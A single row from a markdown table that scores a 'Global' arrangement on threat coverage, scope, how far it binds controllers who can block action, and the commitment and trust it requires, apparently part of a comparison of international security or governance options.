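| **Global** | 4: covers most dangers, except those from controllers and their friends | 5: any threat to peace, anywhere | 2: applies to controllers on paper, but they can block action | 1: needs the widest commitment from members and the most trust from outsiders |
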